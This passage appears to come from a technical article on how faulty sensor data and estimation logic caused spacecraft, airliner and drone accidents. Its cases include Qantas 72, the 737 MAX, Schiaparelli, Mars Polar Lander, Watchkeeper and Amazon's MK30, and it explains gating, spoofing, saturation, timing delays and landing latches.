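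DART's controller responded to the false estimates with repeated thruster firings, which used up propellant far too fast. The collision also required a failure involving DART's video sensor, which could measure the direction to the satellite and, at close range, the distance. The software would switch on the distance measurement only after DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius, 200 m behind the satellite. DART's poor position estimate caused it to miss the sphere by less than 2 m. It then had an increasingly accurate direction to the satellite but no good measurement of the distance.

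DART's collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data. At the moment of collision, those data placed DART 130 m from the satellite and retreating at 0.3 m/s, when it was actually closing at 1.5 m/s. Hitomi's check on its Sun angle had the same weakness. The DART board recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a collision-avoidance sensor entirely independent of the main navigation sensors.

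Both spacecraft survived, and the satellite resumed work after an automatic reset. The board had no wreckage to examine, so it relied on telemetry, hardware tests and simulations. The receiver's error of 0.6 m/s was harder to handle than a complete failure would have been. The board also criticised the pre-flight fault analysis, which had considered navigation components that stopped working but not ones that kept working badly.

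### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

When three sensors measure the same quantity, software can compare their readings with one another and doesn't need a prediction. The usual method is to take the median, because one wild value cannot move it far. The Airbus A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, and its flight control computers compare their readings 25 times a second. On 7 October 2008, false readings passed this comparison on Qantas Flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth.

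The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units, the computers that process such readings, began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched down. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

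The ATSB's full report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the spikes got through. For most flight data, the computers used the median of the three values. They could not do this for angle of attack, because two of the three sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, those two can be wrong in the same way, and the median would then exclude the better sensor on the left. So the computers used the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, with several protections against a bad value from either.

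If one of the two deviated too far from the median, the computers stopped using both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than a second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight. The logic handled sudden permanent errors, slow runaways and single spikes well, but it could not handle the case in the ATSB's reconstruction of the first pitch-down.

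1. A spike from the first unit started the 1.2-second hold. The held value was 2.3 degrees, which was correct.
2. The spike ended in less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. When the hold expired, the computers took a fresh average of sensors 1 and 2. For this one sample they neither compared the readings with the median nor limited how fast the value could change.
4. A second spike was present at that moment. Sensor 1 gave 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 gave 2.3, so the average came to about 26 degrees.

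An angle of attack of 26 degrees would mean that the aircraft was stalling. Two automatic protections lowered the nose, one moving the elevators by 4 degrees and the other by 6. The computers normally limited how fast the value could change, to reduce the effect of bad readings, but after the spike ended this safeguard prolonged the error by making the false value decline slowly. The pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

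The evidence for this sequence is good but partly indirect. The flight recorder captured spikes of 50.6 degrees and the elevator movements, but not every sample the computers used. Airbus fed the two-spike pattern into its engineering simulator and reproduced the recorded elevator movement when the false average lasted about 0.4 seconds after the hold. The pilots' inputs could not explain the start of that movement, and the movement was enough to explain the aircraft's motion without turbulence. The second pitch-down needed a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes.

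The spikes probably came from a unit that labeled the value of one quantity as another, for reasons that remain unknown. This had happened only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, Flight 72 was the only known case in which such data moved the aircraft. Airbus redesigned the logic even though this rate was acceptable for an event of this severity under the certification rules of the time. A crash was also unlikely, because the designers had kept these protections from acting on brief spikes close to the ground.

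The failure was in how the system returned to normal after rejecting a value. The designers had assumed that a bad value would either go away or persist long enough for the one-second rule to catch it. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations all failed to reveal that a fault could also come and go.

### One sensor and no comparison

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but its automatic trim function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), originally used readings from only one at a time. MCAS exists because the MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which make the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. It compensates by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activates only in manual flight with the flaps up.

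Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. Mechanics had recently replaced its left sensor with a unit that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and the new sensor's readings differed from the right sensor's by about 21 degrees. On the previous flight, with the same sensor, another crew had stopped the repeated nose-down commands by switching off the electric trim.

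Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, after an angle-of-attack sensor failed in flight. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) records that both of the aircraft's sensors gave normal values during the take-off roll. Shortly after lift-off, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three quarters of a second, while the right never went above 15.3 degrees.

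In filter terms, MCAS had a gain of 1 and no gate, so it acted on whatever angle of attack its one sensor gave. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in its review of the aircraft (FAA (2020)), identified two further features that turned a false reading into a loss of control. First, each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of its current position. Second, whenever the pilots countered a command with their electric trim switches, releasing the switches reset MCAS, and it commanded nose-down again five seconds later if the false reading continued.

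The flight recorder on Flight 302 captured four of these activations, although the third did not move the stabiliser. The pilots pulled on the control column with forces of 90 to 110 pounds (roughly 400 to 490 newtons). After the last activation, the nose kept dropping despite their efforts. When the recording ended, about five minutes after take-off, the aircraft was more than 40 degrees nose-down at 500 knots.

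The revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS from acting when their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The disagreements on both accident flights were several times larger, so even a loose limit would have stopped it. Boeing also restricted MCAS to one activation per episode of high angle of attack, and capped its total movement so that the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

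Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but can't show which one is wrong. This hardly matters for MCAS, because airliners seldom enter the conditions it handles and can fly without it for a while. Because the A330's computers controlled the whole flight path, they had to keep using some value for angle of attack. The designers therefore needed a third sensor and the elaborate logic that eventually let the spikes through.

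Like the losses of Hitomi and HAKUTO-R, the MAX accidents count as estimation failures, because MCAS would not have activated if it had received the true angle of attack. But investigators did not blame the single sensor alone. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators as also faulting Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would react within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The crew also had to cope with several misleading warnings at once. The only message that would have identified the problem was an alert that the two sensors disagreed, and it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. The FAA says Boeing had meant the alert to be standard.

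### False signals that shift slowly

Comparing sensors works when their faults are independent. The designers of the A330 knew that if two angle-of-attack readings were wrong by similar amounts at the same time, the logic would reject the correct third one. They accepted this because two simultaneous failures were extremely improbable. That reasoning covers only accidental faults, because someone who wants to mislead a vehicle can make false data look consistent.

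The best-known form of such deception is spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates positioning-satellite signals so that a receiver calculates a wrong position. If the false position suddenly differs from the true one by a kilometre, the innovation is enormous and a gate rejects the reading. A false position that starts close to the truth and moves away slowly is much harder to catch, because the gate compares each reading with the current estimate, which earlier false readings have already shifted. Each innovation therefore stays small while the total error grows.

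Suppose the altitude filter has process noise of q = 0.5 m² and takes its readings from a satellite receiver. When the drone descends by 1 m per reading, the innovation settles at −2 m. S is 2 m², so y²/S is 2, far below the three-sigma threshold of 9. If the drone instead hovers while a false signal makes the measured altitude fall by 1 m per reading, the filter receives the same numbers and produces the same estimates, and the gate accepts every reading. A controller that is holding altitude would then make the drone climb.

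With a tighter gate, a false signal must shift more slowly to go unnoticed, but the filter also rejects real movements that its model does not predict, as in the constant-altitude example. A looser gate lets the filter recover from errors in its estimate, but also lets it follow false signals.

Adding an IMU or cameras only partly solves this problem. They readily expose a false position that jumps or accelerates hard, because they would have measured such a movement if it were real. They help less over longer periods because their position estimates drift, and designers add satellite positioning to correct that drift. When the satellite position and the odometry move apart by a few centimetres a second, the usual cause is odometry drift. A well-designed filter therefore corrects the odometry towards the satellite position, which is wrong if the satellite signal is false. The protection is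 also weakest when the other sensors are performing badly, because the covariance then grows and the gate widens.

Testing many innovations together can reveal a persistent disagreement between the model and the measurements that testing them one at a time would miss. In the altitude example, a single innovation of −2 m is unremarkable. But if the filter's assumptions were right, the average of 20 successive innovations would have a standard deviation of only 0.32 m, so an average of −2 m is more than six standard deviations from zero. This test cannot distinguish a false signal from a real descent that the model leaves out, and the two require opposite responses. To separate them, the vehicle needs a position reference that the false signal does not affect, such as a landmark whose map position is already known.

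## Saturated, missing and late data

A gate compares a measurement with a prediction, which helps only if the software treats the reading as a measurement and has the correct time for it. Both conditions can fail when a sensor has a common fault, such as sticking at its limit, delivering nothing usable, or sending readings late or with the wrong time. The accidents and near-accident below all involved conventional estimators and controllers.

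### A sensor at its limit

Every sensor has a maximum value it can report. If the real quantity goes higher, the sensor saturates and keeps reporting the maximum, which looks like a steady, plausible reading. With a range finder, the resulting error usually ends when the sensor recovers, because the next good reading corrects the estimate. Saturation in an IMU causes an error in the estimate that remains after the sensor recovers, because the estimator integrates the readings.

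Suppose an accelerometer can measure up to 16 g, and a drone takes a knock of 20 g for 50 ms. The sensor misses 4 g for that time, so the estimated velocity is wrong by 4 × 9.8 × 0.05, or about 2 m/s. The accelerometer then works perfectly again, but the position estimate drifts by another 2 m every second until a different sensor corrects it. Similarly, a gyroscope limited to 1,000 degrees per second leaves an attitude error of 20 degrees if the drone spins at 1,200 for a tenth of a second. (IMU saturation also affected a racing drone, as the section on drone racing describes.)

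In most navigation filters, IMU readings drive the prediction step and have no innovation of their own, so a gate never tests them. When a gyroscope saturates, the covariance keeps growing at its usual slow rate, because the process noise q is set for a gyroscope that works normally. Engineers can program the filter to raise q sharply during saturation, which gives the next camera or satellite fix a high gain.

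### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars to test a landing system for a later mission. It crashed on 19 October 2016 after its software calculated that it was already below the ground. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the inquiry board's findings, and the first two heights in this timeline come from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

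| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys at a height of 12 km and about twice the speed of sound. The IMU saturates shortly afterwards. |
| 14:46:03 | The front heat shield falls away, at 7.8 km. |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on. |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar data despite a failed consistency check. |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its back shell and parachute. |
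| 14:46:51 | The braking thrusters start. |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, at about 3.7 km. |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s, 37 seconds before the planned landing time. |

Schiaparelli had one IMU and calculated its attitude by integrating the rotation rates. When the parachute inflated, the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second, and its pitch rate exceeded the gyroscope's limit. The IMU set a saturation flag, and while the flag was on, for about one second, the software integrated a constant rate equal to the limit. The calculated attitude therefore kept turning one way while the lander swung back and forth. The resulting error was about 165 degrees, which made the calculated attitude nearly upside down.

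An error of 165 degrees in about a second implies a limit of very roughly 165 degrees per second. At 2.5 swings a second, a lander that reaches this rate swings only about 10 degrees to each side, and it exceeds the limit for a small part of each swing. The damage came from the flag staying on much longer than that. The engineers believed it would last 15 ms, which would have added an error of 2 or 3 degrees. Nobody recorded the real duration when accepting the IMU from its supplier, and nobody tested how the delivered unit behaved in saturation. The board concluded that Schiaparelli would probably have landed successfully with a 15 ms flag. (The software also gave the saturated rate the wrong sign, but an error this large does the same harm in either direction.)

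The wrong attitude had no serious effect until the radar came on. The radar measured distance along the lander's axis, and the software calculated altitude by multiplying this distance by the cosine of the axis's angle from the vertical. The lander was hanging almost straight down, so the correct multiplier was close to 1. With the wrong angle of 165 degrees, the multiplier was −0.97, so at a true height of 3.7 km the calculated altitude would be about −3.6 km.

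A consistency check between the radar and the IMU failed for more than five seconds. The designers had planned for such a failure but assumed that only the radar could cause it. Since a landing was impossible without radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar data anyway after a time limit. The software then combined those data with the wrong attitude. In the same situation, the software on ispace's first lander did the opposite and discarded the range finder's data. Neither design allowed for an error in the estimate.

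The negative altitude met the condition for releasing the parachute, which required only an altitude below a calculated limit. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The software was designed to stop them when the sum of the lander's potential and kinetic energy was low enough. At an altitude of −3.6 km in Martian gravity, this sum is negative at any speed below about 160 m/s, so the software stopped the thrusters as soon as their control logic allowed. The lander fell the rest of the way while its computer ran the program for operations on the ground.

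Telemetry reached an orbiter until a few seconds before impact, so the evidence for this sequence is strong. The board could also check the gyroscope against the IMU's accelerometers, which registered the rotation because the IMU was mounted away from the lander's centre of gravity. The rates calculated from the accelerometers agreed well with the gyroscope's. The IMU had no hardware fault, and the lander really had swung that fast.

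Pre-launch simulations had shown that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but the engineers did not test worse combinations of conditions around that case. Their parachute model also left out the rapid changes in a canopy's area at supersonic speed, and the board found that these changes were enough to explain the high rates. NASA's more detailed model produced saturation in a significant number of runs. The ground tests could not reveal the problem with the flag because the test bench could not feed realistic motion to the IMU. The simulations used a mathematical model of the IMU that the main contractor had written and the supplier had not formally validated.

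Simple checks could have exposed the error. The board pointed out that altitude cannot be negative, or drop from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down. But detecting the error would not have been enough, because the software had no backup mode. The board thought that with such a mode, the lander could have used its radar to find the vertical and might still have landed.

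### Thirty-six seconds without a range reading

The second ispace lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025 because its altitude measurements began too late. According to ispace's *Technical Cause Analysis* (2025), the laser range finder should have delivered its first valid reading at a height of 3 km or more. The lander passed 3 km at 04:14:39, Japan time. The first valid reading came 36 seconds later, at 893 m.

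The lander did not begin to brake hard until then. At about 650 m it was descending at 66 m/s instead of the planned 44 m/s. To stop within that distance, it needed a steady deceleration of 3.4 m/s², rather than the 1.5 m/s² needed at the planned speed, but it averaged less than 3 m/s². Its last telemetry, at 04:15:26, showed an altitude of 192 m and a speed of 42 m/s. (Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing* gives 193 m.) ispace estimates that it hit the ground about five seconds later at 14 to 20 m/s. The screen at the company's public event showed an altitude of 52 m because the display software filled gaps in the telemetry by extending the recent trend.

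The altitude estimate may have been fairly good throughout. In ispace's published telemetry, the altitude falls by 65 m each second before the first valid reading and by an average of 73 m each second over the interval that includes it. This suggests that the reading corrected the estimate by tens of metres, not kilometres. If so, the lander had a usable altitude but did not use it to brake, and the accident was only partly an estimation failure. ispace does not state the rule that delayed the braking.

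ispace based the 3 km figure on tests and an assumption about the effect of speed. The manufacturer specified a range of up to 14 km. In ispace's outdoor tests, a stationary range finder reached about 7.5 km under the reflectivity conditions expected at the landing site. The descent required measurements from 3 to 10 km at 70 to 200 m/s, but the fastest test reached only 89 m/s, over a distance of 1.5 km. ispace considered using an aircraft but found no practical way to do so. The manufacturer said speed might reduce the range by 30 per cent at worst. ispace allowed for 60 per cent, which reduced the 7.5 km to 3 km.

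In another test, over darker ground on Mount Fuji, the stationary range finder reached only about 3 km. The same 60 per cent reduction would have cut that to 1.2 km, not far above the 893 m in flight. ispace lists four possible causes: darker ground than expected, radiation damage during the flight, poor performance at high speed, and a shallower beam angle and weaker laser than on the first mission. Payload reports that the model was new to ispace because the supplier of the previous one had stopped making it.

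Resilience carried two range finders, and both gave the same results. ispace's *External Review Task Force Report* (2026) found that the company's fault-handling requirements covered the failure of one unit but not of both. The only sources of altitude were an IMU and the range finders, so the software had no alternative when both range finders underperformed. Engineers had identified this risk at a design review and told managers at ispace and its software supplier, Draper, but ispace's managers underestimated its probability. The lander also had about 4 per cent more propellant than the limit given to Draper, and a design that used the extra propellant could have approached more safely.

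The task force recommended adding terrain-relative navigation, which finds a vehicle's position by matching camera images with a map. It warned that the new system must calculate altitude without an existing altitude estimate, or it would not be an independent source. Four of the 12 members were ispace staff and one worked for Draper, but the report is fairly critical of ispace's testing and its judgement of risk.

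### An error message read as flight data

The first Ariane 5 rocket, Flight 501, broke up on 4 June 1996 because its main computer treated an error message as flight data. Resilience, by contrast, had a way to tell valid range readings from invalid ones.

Ariane 5's two inertial units ran software from the older Ariane 4, including an alignment function that served no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and one of the function's internal values became too large for the 16-bit integer meant to hold it. The specification required a unit to stop after such an error. Since both units ran the same software, both stopped.

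The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern to the main computer, which treated the bits as measurements and swivelled the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight and began to break up about 37 seconds after launch. Its sensors had been working, and the inquiry board noted that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of attitude.

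Engineers can prevent this kind of confusion by attaching a validity flag to every message and making the receiving software check it. The filter can then treat an invalid reading as missing. If the gap lasts, the controller needs a plan, which Resilience lacked, for when the covariance becomes too large.

### What a delay costs

Even a correct measurement is out of date by the time the estimator uses it. A camera takes time to expose and transfer an image, and software takes more time to find and match features. If the estimator treats the result as current, the delay affects control in two ways.

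The first is a loss of stability. Suppose a drone sways from side to side three times a second, so that a full cycle of 360 degrees takes 333 ms. A delay of 50 ms is 15 per cent of the cycle, or 54 degrees of phase. In general, a delay of τ seconds at a frequency of f cycles per second costs

φ = 360 · f · τ degrees

A controller's corrections always lag behind the motion. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, a correction meant to oppose the sway strengthens it instead. Engineers assess this danger at the crossover frequency, where the gain around the control loop falls to 1. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at that frequency before it becomes unstable, commonly 45 to 60 degrees. With a crossover at 3 Hz, the 50 ms delay would use up nearly all of a 60-degree margin and would make a loop with a 45-degree margin unstable. With a crossover at 1 Hz, the same delay uses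 only 18 degrees, so a slower controller can tolerate it but responds more slowly to gusts.

The second effect is an error in position. At 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h, a pose that is 20 ms old places the drone 28 × 0.020 = 0.56 m from its true position. If the drone is also rotating at 300 degrees per second, the attitude is off by 6 degrees.

### Replaying the recent past

An estimator can remove most of this error if it knows when the sensor took each measurement. It keeps a short history of its own estimates and of the IMU readings, which arrive almost without delay. Suppose a drone flies along a line at a known 28 m/s. A camera takes a picture at 1.000 s, and the software finishes processing it at 1.050 s. The picture correctly gives the drone's position at 1.000 s as 28.30 m. The estimator's position estimate at 1.050 s is 29.40 m, and its gain is 0.5.

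1. The estimator looks up its stored estimate for 1.000 s, which was 28.00 m.
2. It calculates the innovation for that moment, 28.30 − 28.00 = 0.30 m, and corrects the old estimate by half of this, to 28.15 m.
3. It replays the stored IMU readings from 1.000 s to 1.050 s. The drone moved 1.40 m in that time, so the new current estimate is 29.55 m.

The true position at 1.050 s is 29.70 m, so the correction reduces the error from 0.30 m to 0.15 m. Without the timestamp, the estimator would have compared 28.30 m with its current 29.40 m and moved the estimate back to 28.85 m, increasing the error to 0.85 m even though the picture was perfectly accurate.

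Replay also restores most of the lost phase, because the IMU measures fast motion and the delayed images only correct slower drift. It takes memory and processing time, depends on accurate timestamps, and cannot compensate for slow motors. Some VIO systems estimate a constant offset between the camera and IMU clocks in the filter, but a sudden change in the offset can still cause large errors before the filter adapts.

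### Ingenuity's sixth flight

Such a change affected NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity on 22 May 2021. According to *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, the helicopter navigated by visual-inertial odometry (VIO), using 30 pictures a second from a downward-facing camera. The software used each picture's timestamp to predict where known ground features should appear in it.

The helicopter was flying at 4 m/s at a height of 10 m. About 54 seconds into the flight, near the end of a 150 m leg, a fault in the image pipeline lost one picture. That loss alone would have been harmless, but every later picture arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The software compared each one with a prediction for the wrong moment and corrected errors that did not exist.

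NASA does not give the size of the timing error. If each picture carried the timestamp of its neighbour, the error was a thirtieth of a second (33 ms). In that time, a helicopter tilting at 30 degrees per second rotates by 1 degree. At a height of 10 m, this shifts the point its camera faces by 17 cm. The estimator would treat part of this shift as movement over the ground. The controller would then tilt the helicopter to cancel the false movement, and the new tilt would cause another false correction. Such a loop can sustain an oscillation without wind. Ingenuity swung back and forth for the rest of the flight, with roll and pitch excursions of more than 20 degrees and spikes in power use.

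It still landed safely, within about 5 m of its target. Grip gives two main reasons. First, the engineers had designed the control system with a large stability margin that covered timing errors, so the oscillation did not grow out of control. The motors, rotors and power supply also coped with the extra demand. Second, to make landings smoother, the engineers had set the software to stop using the camera in the last part of the descent and rely on the IMU to update its estimate. This ended the false corrections, and the helicopter stopped oscillating, levelled out and touched down at the intended speed. The phase was short enough for the IMU's drift to stay small.

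## False conclusions that a vehicle has landed

Numerical estimates can often recover from bad data, as Ingenuity's did before touchdown. But flight software also has to make yes-or-no checks, such as whether the vehicle is airborne, touching the ground or fully landed. The results enable commands that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as cutting the engines.

Suppose a drone is hovering at 60 m when its range finder gives a single false reading of 0 m. A filter with a gain of 0.5 moves the altitude estimate to 30 m, and five good readings then bring it back to within 1 m of the truth. But if the drone also has a rule that declares it landed and cuts the motors whenever the range finder reads less than 0.3 m, the same false reading triggers that rule. Later readings don't restart the motors, and the drone hits the ground after about 3.5 seconds.

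Engineers call a stored answer like this a latch, because it stays set after the condition that set it has passed. Latches are useful at touchdown, when a vehicle bounces and its sensor readings flicker, because a controller that kept switching between flying and standing could tip the vehicle over. But a latch has no covariance and no innovations to correct it, so a false latch stays set unless engineers write a rule for clearing it.

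Mars Polar Lander and the Watchkeeper drone used hand-written landing rules. Amazon declined to describe how its MK30 drone senses altitude, so it is unclear whether any of the system is learned.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA never regained contact with the Mars Polar Lander after it turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission for NASA. According to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the software probably shut down the engines about 40 m above the surface.

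Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 ms of touchdown, or their thrust could overturn the lander. Since one leg might touch well before the others, a signal from any leg was enough to shut down the engines. The software read the sensors every 10 ms and required two positive readings in a row.

The sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute.

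1. At a height of about 1,500 m, the legs unfolded. A false signal covered two readings in a row, and the software stored "touchdown" for that leg.
2. The leg settled and its sensor returned to normal, but nothing cleared the stored value.
3. About a minute later, the radar measured a height of 40 m, the point at which the software could start to use the touchdown signals. It first checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that still indicated contact. The sensor no longer did, so it passed.
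4. The software now had a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, so it shut down the engines.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 m/s at that point, and after a free fall from 40 m it would have hit the surface at about 22 m/s. The planned speed for the last few metres was about 2.4 m/s, according to NASA's mission description *Entry, Descent And Landing*. The radar reading that enabled the shutdown also showed that the lander was still in the air.

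A false signal caused a shutdown if it covered two readings. A signal of 20 ms or more always did, and one shorter than 10 ms never did. Between those lengths, the outcome depended on when the readings fell, with a 20 per cent chance of a shutdown for a 12 ms signal and 60 per cent for a 16 ms signal. Engineers tested the legs of a similar lander twice at Martian temperatures. The longest signals lasted 26.5 ms in one test and 25 ms in the other, so both would have shut down the engines.

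The system requirements prohibited the software from using the touchdown data until late in the descent, but they did not mention false signals. The engineers left this prohibition out of the more detailed software requirements. The software started reading the sensors early to keep the load on the processor constant.

Testing nearly exposed the error. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were not connected to the software because of a mistake in a wiring drawing. They corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing up on the footpads, but did not unfold the legs again. They also tested the software with a sensor stuck on, and it correctly rejected that signal. The false signal from unfolding the legs got through because it was temporary, like the A330's spikes.

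Before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. After the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, described its software and tests, the team had no further concerns. The error was discovered only after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a simulated touchdown button too early. The engineer released it at once, but the simulated engines still shut down later. The next lander's software has an added line that resets the stored value at every reading.

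The cause remains an inference, because the lander sent no telemetry during its descent. The board had "little doubt" about the cause, but it assumed that the lander was still working properly when its engines started. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six other causes that the board considered plausible, including a micrometeoroid hit on the heat shield and a collision with the parachute or back shell after landing.

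### Two Watchkeeper drones

Investigators had much better data on the Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone with an 11 m wingspan that lands on a runway by itself. After touchdown, its software moves the tail surfaces to push the nose down so that the nosewheel can steer. Two Watchkeepers crashed because the software did this while they were still flying.

The first drone crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. According to FlightGlobal's summary of the official inquiry, turbulence set off a false touchdown signal at a height of 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 m). The crew had selected a master override that suppresses all automatic aborts. Their screens showed that the drone had landed, and they learned of the crash from a call on the tower's radio frequency. The inquiry found that the computer had worked as designed but not as intended. IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound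 UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* reported that Air Marshal Dick Garwood, the head of the Defence Safety Authority, called the computer's logic "not fit for purpose".

The second crashed in fog at Boscombe Down on 2 November 2015. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry into an Accident Involving a Watchkeeper Unmanned Aircraft* (2016) sets out the landing rule in detail. If the laser altimeters read less than 1 m for a tenth of a second, the software began to look for a touchdown. It registered one if, for another tenth of a second,

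a − ω > 7

where a is roughly the upward acceleration in m/s², beyond that of steady flight, and ω is the pitch rate in degrees per second, negative when the nose is dropping. The idea was that the main wheels hit the runway with a jolt, and then the nose comes down. But the formula adds the two effects together, so a dropping nose can meet the condition with hardly any jolt. An acceleration of 1 m/s² and a pitch rate of −6.5 degrees per second give 7.5.

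The lasers switched on about 110 m up, where the landing sequence began. The cloud just below reflected their light, so they read less than 1 m on all three approaches. The software was designed to abort a landing if it could not confirm a touchdown within 2.8 seconds, and it did so on the first two approaches. For the third, the crew selected the master override to make sure the drone would land. Following their reference cards, they had already overridden a ground-proximity abort that cloud was known to trigger.

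| Time (UTC) | Height | Event on the third approach |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 110 m | The lasers read 0.34 m and 0.94 m. |
| 15:49:47.2 | | The software registers a touchdown, then a bounce. |
| 15:49:48.8 | | The time limit expires, but the override blocks the abort. |
| 15:49:49.5 | 99 m | A small upward acceleration ends the supposed bounce, and the software latches "on ground". |
| 15:50:25.5 | 41 m | The software rejects both lasers because their readings fail a consistency check. |
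| 15:50:46.3 | 7 m | The drone starts to level off for landing, and the software pushes its nose down. |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 m | The drone hits the runway 35 degrees nose-down. |

At 41 m, the software rejected the laser readings but kept the false conclusion it had drawn from them, that the drone had landed. The altitude estimate that guided the approach was good throughout, since the drone followed its glide path and began to level off at the planned height. For nearly a minute, the same computer recorded the drone as landed while its altitude estimate was roughly correct. The accident still counts as an estimation failure, because the software would not have pushed the nose down if it had correctly determined that the drone was still in the air.

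An earlier drone, the Hermes 450, had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear to detect the ground. Some of these switches had failed, and the Army wanted the Watchkeeper to use rough landing strips, which would have damaged the switches more often. The manufacturer, Thales, therefore replaced the switch with the software rule. The Watchkeeper has a switch on its nosewheel, but only to keep its high-powered laser and radar from operating on the ground. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the inquiry panel warned that the flawed logic still carried an "undefined safety risk" unless someone could show that no other conditions would trigger it.

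### The Amazon MK30 crashes

Amazon removed contact switches from its MK30 delivery drone before two of the drones crashed, but it is disputed whether the switches would have prevented the crashes. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 was returning to its pad at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m). Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 m).

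The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* repeats this finding. Two failures so close together also suggest a shared cause rather than two broken sensors.

Citing NTSB documents, Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar (a laser range sensor) more prone to errors in rain (*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, Claims Journal, 2025). The false readings led the software to conclude that the drones had landed. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The NTSB record also classifies the weather as suitable for visual flight,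 but light rain can fall in such conditions. Rain is therefore a doubtful trigger, but the accounts agree on the false altitude and the software update.

Bloomberg's sources also said that the previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in on landing. Its software accepted a landing when at least two of its three sensors, the two prongs and the lidar, indicated one. Under that rule, a false lidar reading in the air would not have been enough on its own. The reason for removing the prongs is unclear. One source pointed out that Amazon had designed the MK27 to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet.

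Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. Its spokesperson said that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessor. She added that Amazon now used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing in March 2025. Any substitute the MK30 had for the prongs in December did not stop either drone from cutting its motors, and Amazon has not published enough about the software to show why.

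### Safer landing rules and their costs

A landing rule can require several sensors to agree, but this helps less when the same disturbance can mislead all of them. The Watchkeeper's two lasers pointed into the same cloud. On Mars Polar Lander, a rule requiring two legs to agree might not have helped, because the unfolding shook all three. In the second leg test, the board judged that two of the legs would each have signalled a touchdown. The same disturbance is less likely to mislead both a contact switch and a range finder. But if the rule needs both to detect a landing, a broken switch can keep a drone's propellers turning after it lands, possibly next to a person.

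Requiring a signal to last longer filters out brief errors but delays the response to a real landing. In tests of Mars Polar Lander's legs, the longest average duration of a false signal was about 33 ms, which can cover four readings. To ignore a signal of that length, the software would have had to require five readings in a row. That takes 40 to 50 ms after a real touchdown, and the engines had to stop within 50 ms. A longer wait wouldn't help against an error that persists, such as a laser reflection from thick cloud.

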